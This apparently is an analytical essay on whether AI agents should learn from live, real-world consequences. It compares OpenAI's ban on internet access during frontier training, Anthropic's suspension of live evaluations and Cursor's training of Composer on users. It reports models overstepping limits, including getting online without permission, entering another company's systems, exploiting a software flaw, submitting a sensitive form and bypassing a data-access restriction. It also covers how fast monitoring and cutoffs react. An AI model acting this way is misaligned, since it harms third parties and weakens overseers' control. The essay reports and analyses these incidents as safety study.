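The rule followed incidents in which models got online without permission. In July, research models entered another company's systems. In September, a model in training gained limited internet access. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. Its new controls can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds, which is much faster, though an agent can still do a lot in that time.

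OpenAI presents its ban on live internet access during frontier model training as temporary, lasting until better safeguards are in place (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*). The ban is also incomplete, because tests still need some outside connections.

In October, Anthropic also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, after Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. The suspension will last until Anthropic can confirm that its safeguards stop such behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form or got around a restriction on access to data. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. According to Europa Press' *Anthropic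 desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026), Claude's task was ambiguous or impossible in many of the cases. This matters for trial and error because a learner has the most to gain from trying something unusual when a task is hard.

A third set of incidents came from tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. That rate, 21%, would rule out live training, but it is weak evidence about ordinary use, because the task was a hacking challenge and the testers had switched off the model's safeguards against cyberattacks. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests.

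Anthropic's suspension and the British change apply to evaluations, which measure a model without necessarily training it. Of these cases, only OpenAI's rule directly restricts training, so it best supports the claim that safety stops AI learning from real consequences.

### What makes Composer different

Cursor trained Composer on live users in the same year, updating it as often as every five hours. This differs from OpenAI's rule less than it seems to, because the two companies were letting models act under very different conditions.

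| | Composer, learning from users | A frontier model in research, if it had live access |
|---|---|---|
| Range of actions | Reads files, edits code and runs commands for a user's task | Uses whatever tools the training task provides, sometimes alongside thousands of other agents |
| Effects on third parties | Falls mainly on the user who asked for the work | May affect websites and people with no part in the task |
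| Reversibility | Usually good for code with a saved history, poor for deleted data | Poor once private data or a false message has reached someone |
| Checks before it acts | Automated tests before each release, and a user who can watch | May not have finished safety training, and nobody watches most actions |

The difference in third-party effects also changes what a model can learn. If Composer breaks a user's program, that user deletes the edit or complains, and the reward falls. But if an agent annoys a website's owner while finding its user a cheap flight, the user is pleased and the reward rises. The owner has no way to give feedback, so live training on users' reactions would teach the agent to keep doing this. Of the five conditions that make a mistake tolerable, general agents are perhaps most likely to fail the condition that the operator bears the harm.

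Suppose a company trains a browsing agent on a million live tasks per round, with a new round every five hours, and one task in 100,000 seriously harms an outsider. That is 10 harms a round, or 48 a day. These harms are a weaker reason to avoid live training if the company has already released the agent and customers give it those million tasks anyway, because most of them then happen whether or not the company trains on the records. Training on the records adds only the harm from deliberate experiments and from updates that make the agent worse.

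OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* distinguishes its research settings from those in which customers use released models. Under OpenAI's rule, a company could still train its models offline until they are safe enough to release, then let them work on the live internet for customers and use the results to improve the next version. None of the public documents establishes that OpenAI trains its browsing agents this way.

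### Does the platform case carry over?

On one view, platforms have little bearing on powerful agents. MSN's editors approved every story, Eva could only ask for a swab, and HeartSteps could only send a message. Live exploration was acceptable because people had removed every dangerous action beforehand. Nobody can do this for an agent whose usefulness comes from finding its own way to do a task. Greater skill may even make exploration more dangerous. Amodei and colleagues warned that a coherent bad plan could do more damage than random errors, and the incidents of 2026 look more like coherent plans.

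The best evidence for this view is that developers have lost something because of restrictions. OpenAI gave up 11 days of its most valuable training while competing hard for users, and companies seldom do that for show. Medicine has also restricted live learning for much longer. Thompson's idea is over 90 years old and a better drug is worth billions, yet new drugs still have to go through formal trials.

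Drug companies, though, must satisfy regulators before they can sell a drug, whereas OpenAI wrote its own training rule and can withdraw it. OpenAI is also still developing its standards of evidence. It describes full safety cases (structured arguments from evidence that a risk is acceptable) as a goal, and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Medicine shows that a field can hold back when the law requires it, but it is weaker evidence that companies will hold back for long voluntarily.

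The opposing view is that commercial pressure and easily collected feedback extend live training one step at a time, and that safety limits change its form without ending it. This is close to Christiano's side of the debate with Ngo. Composer is the best evidence for it. In 2016 MSN's bandit only chose among headlines, but ten years later Cursor was letting an agent with tools learn from its live users. Each step relied on a safeguard that limited the harm from mistakes, such as an editor's approval, a safety driver or automated tests. Waymo's two loops show how much real experience can still reach training when the safeguards are strict.

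The pressure will probably be strongest where the restrictions now apply. Сизов (2026) notes in the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* that Anthropic has admitted alignment training isn't yet sufficient for search and computer use. These skills are central to the agents Anthropic wants to sell to professionals. Real websites change, block visitors and contain odd forms that no stored copy reproduces, so records of real use should be especially valuable for improving these skills.

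Real consequences also affect OpenAI's models before release, though less directly. According to 日本時事新聞, staff first use a new model for their own work, with access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. What the model does there helps OpenAI decide whether to release it. People make that decision, as they do with A/B tests, but a model that causes trouble in real use is less likely to be released.

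Live training has spread to agents like Composer, but that doesn't guarantee it will spread further. Composer's users own the code it might damage and can usually tell when it has. Neither would be true of an agent that negotiates contracts or manages a factory, and a few bad incidents could bring in regulation like that in medicine. But people who hold the special-case view have to explain why companies would stop at agents like Composer, when every released agent already produces records of what it did and how customers reacted. Danger to third parties is a good reason to stop there, but whether it is enough depends on someone holding the developer responsible for harm that its customers never notice.
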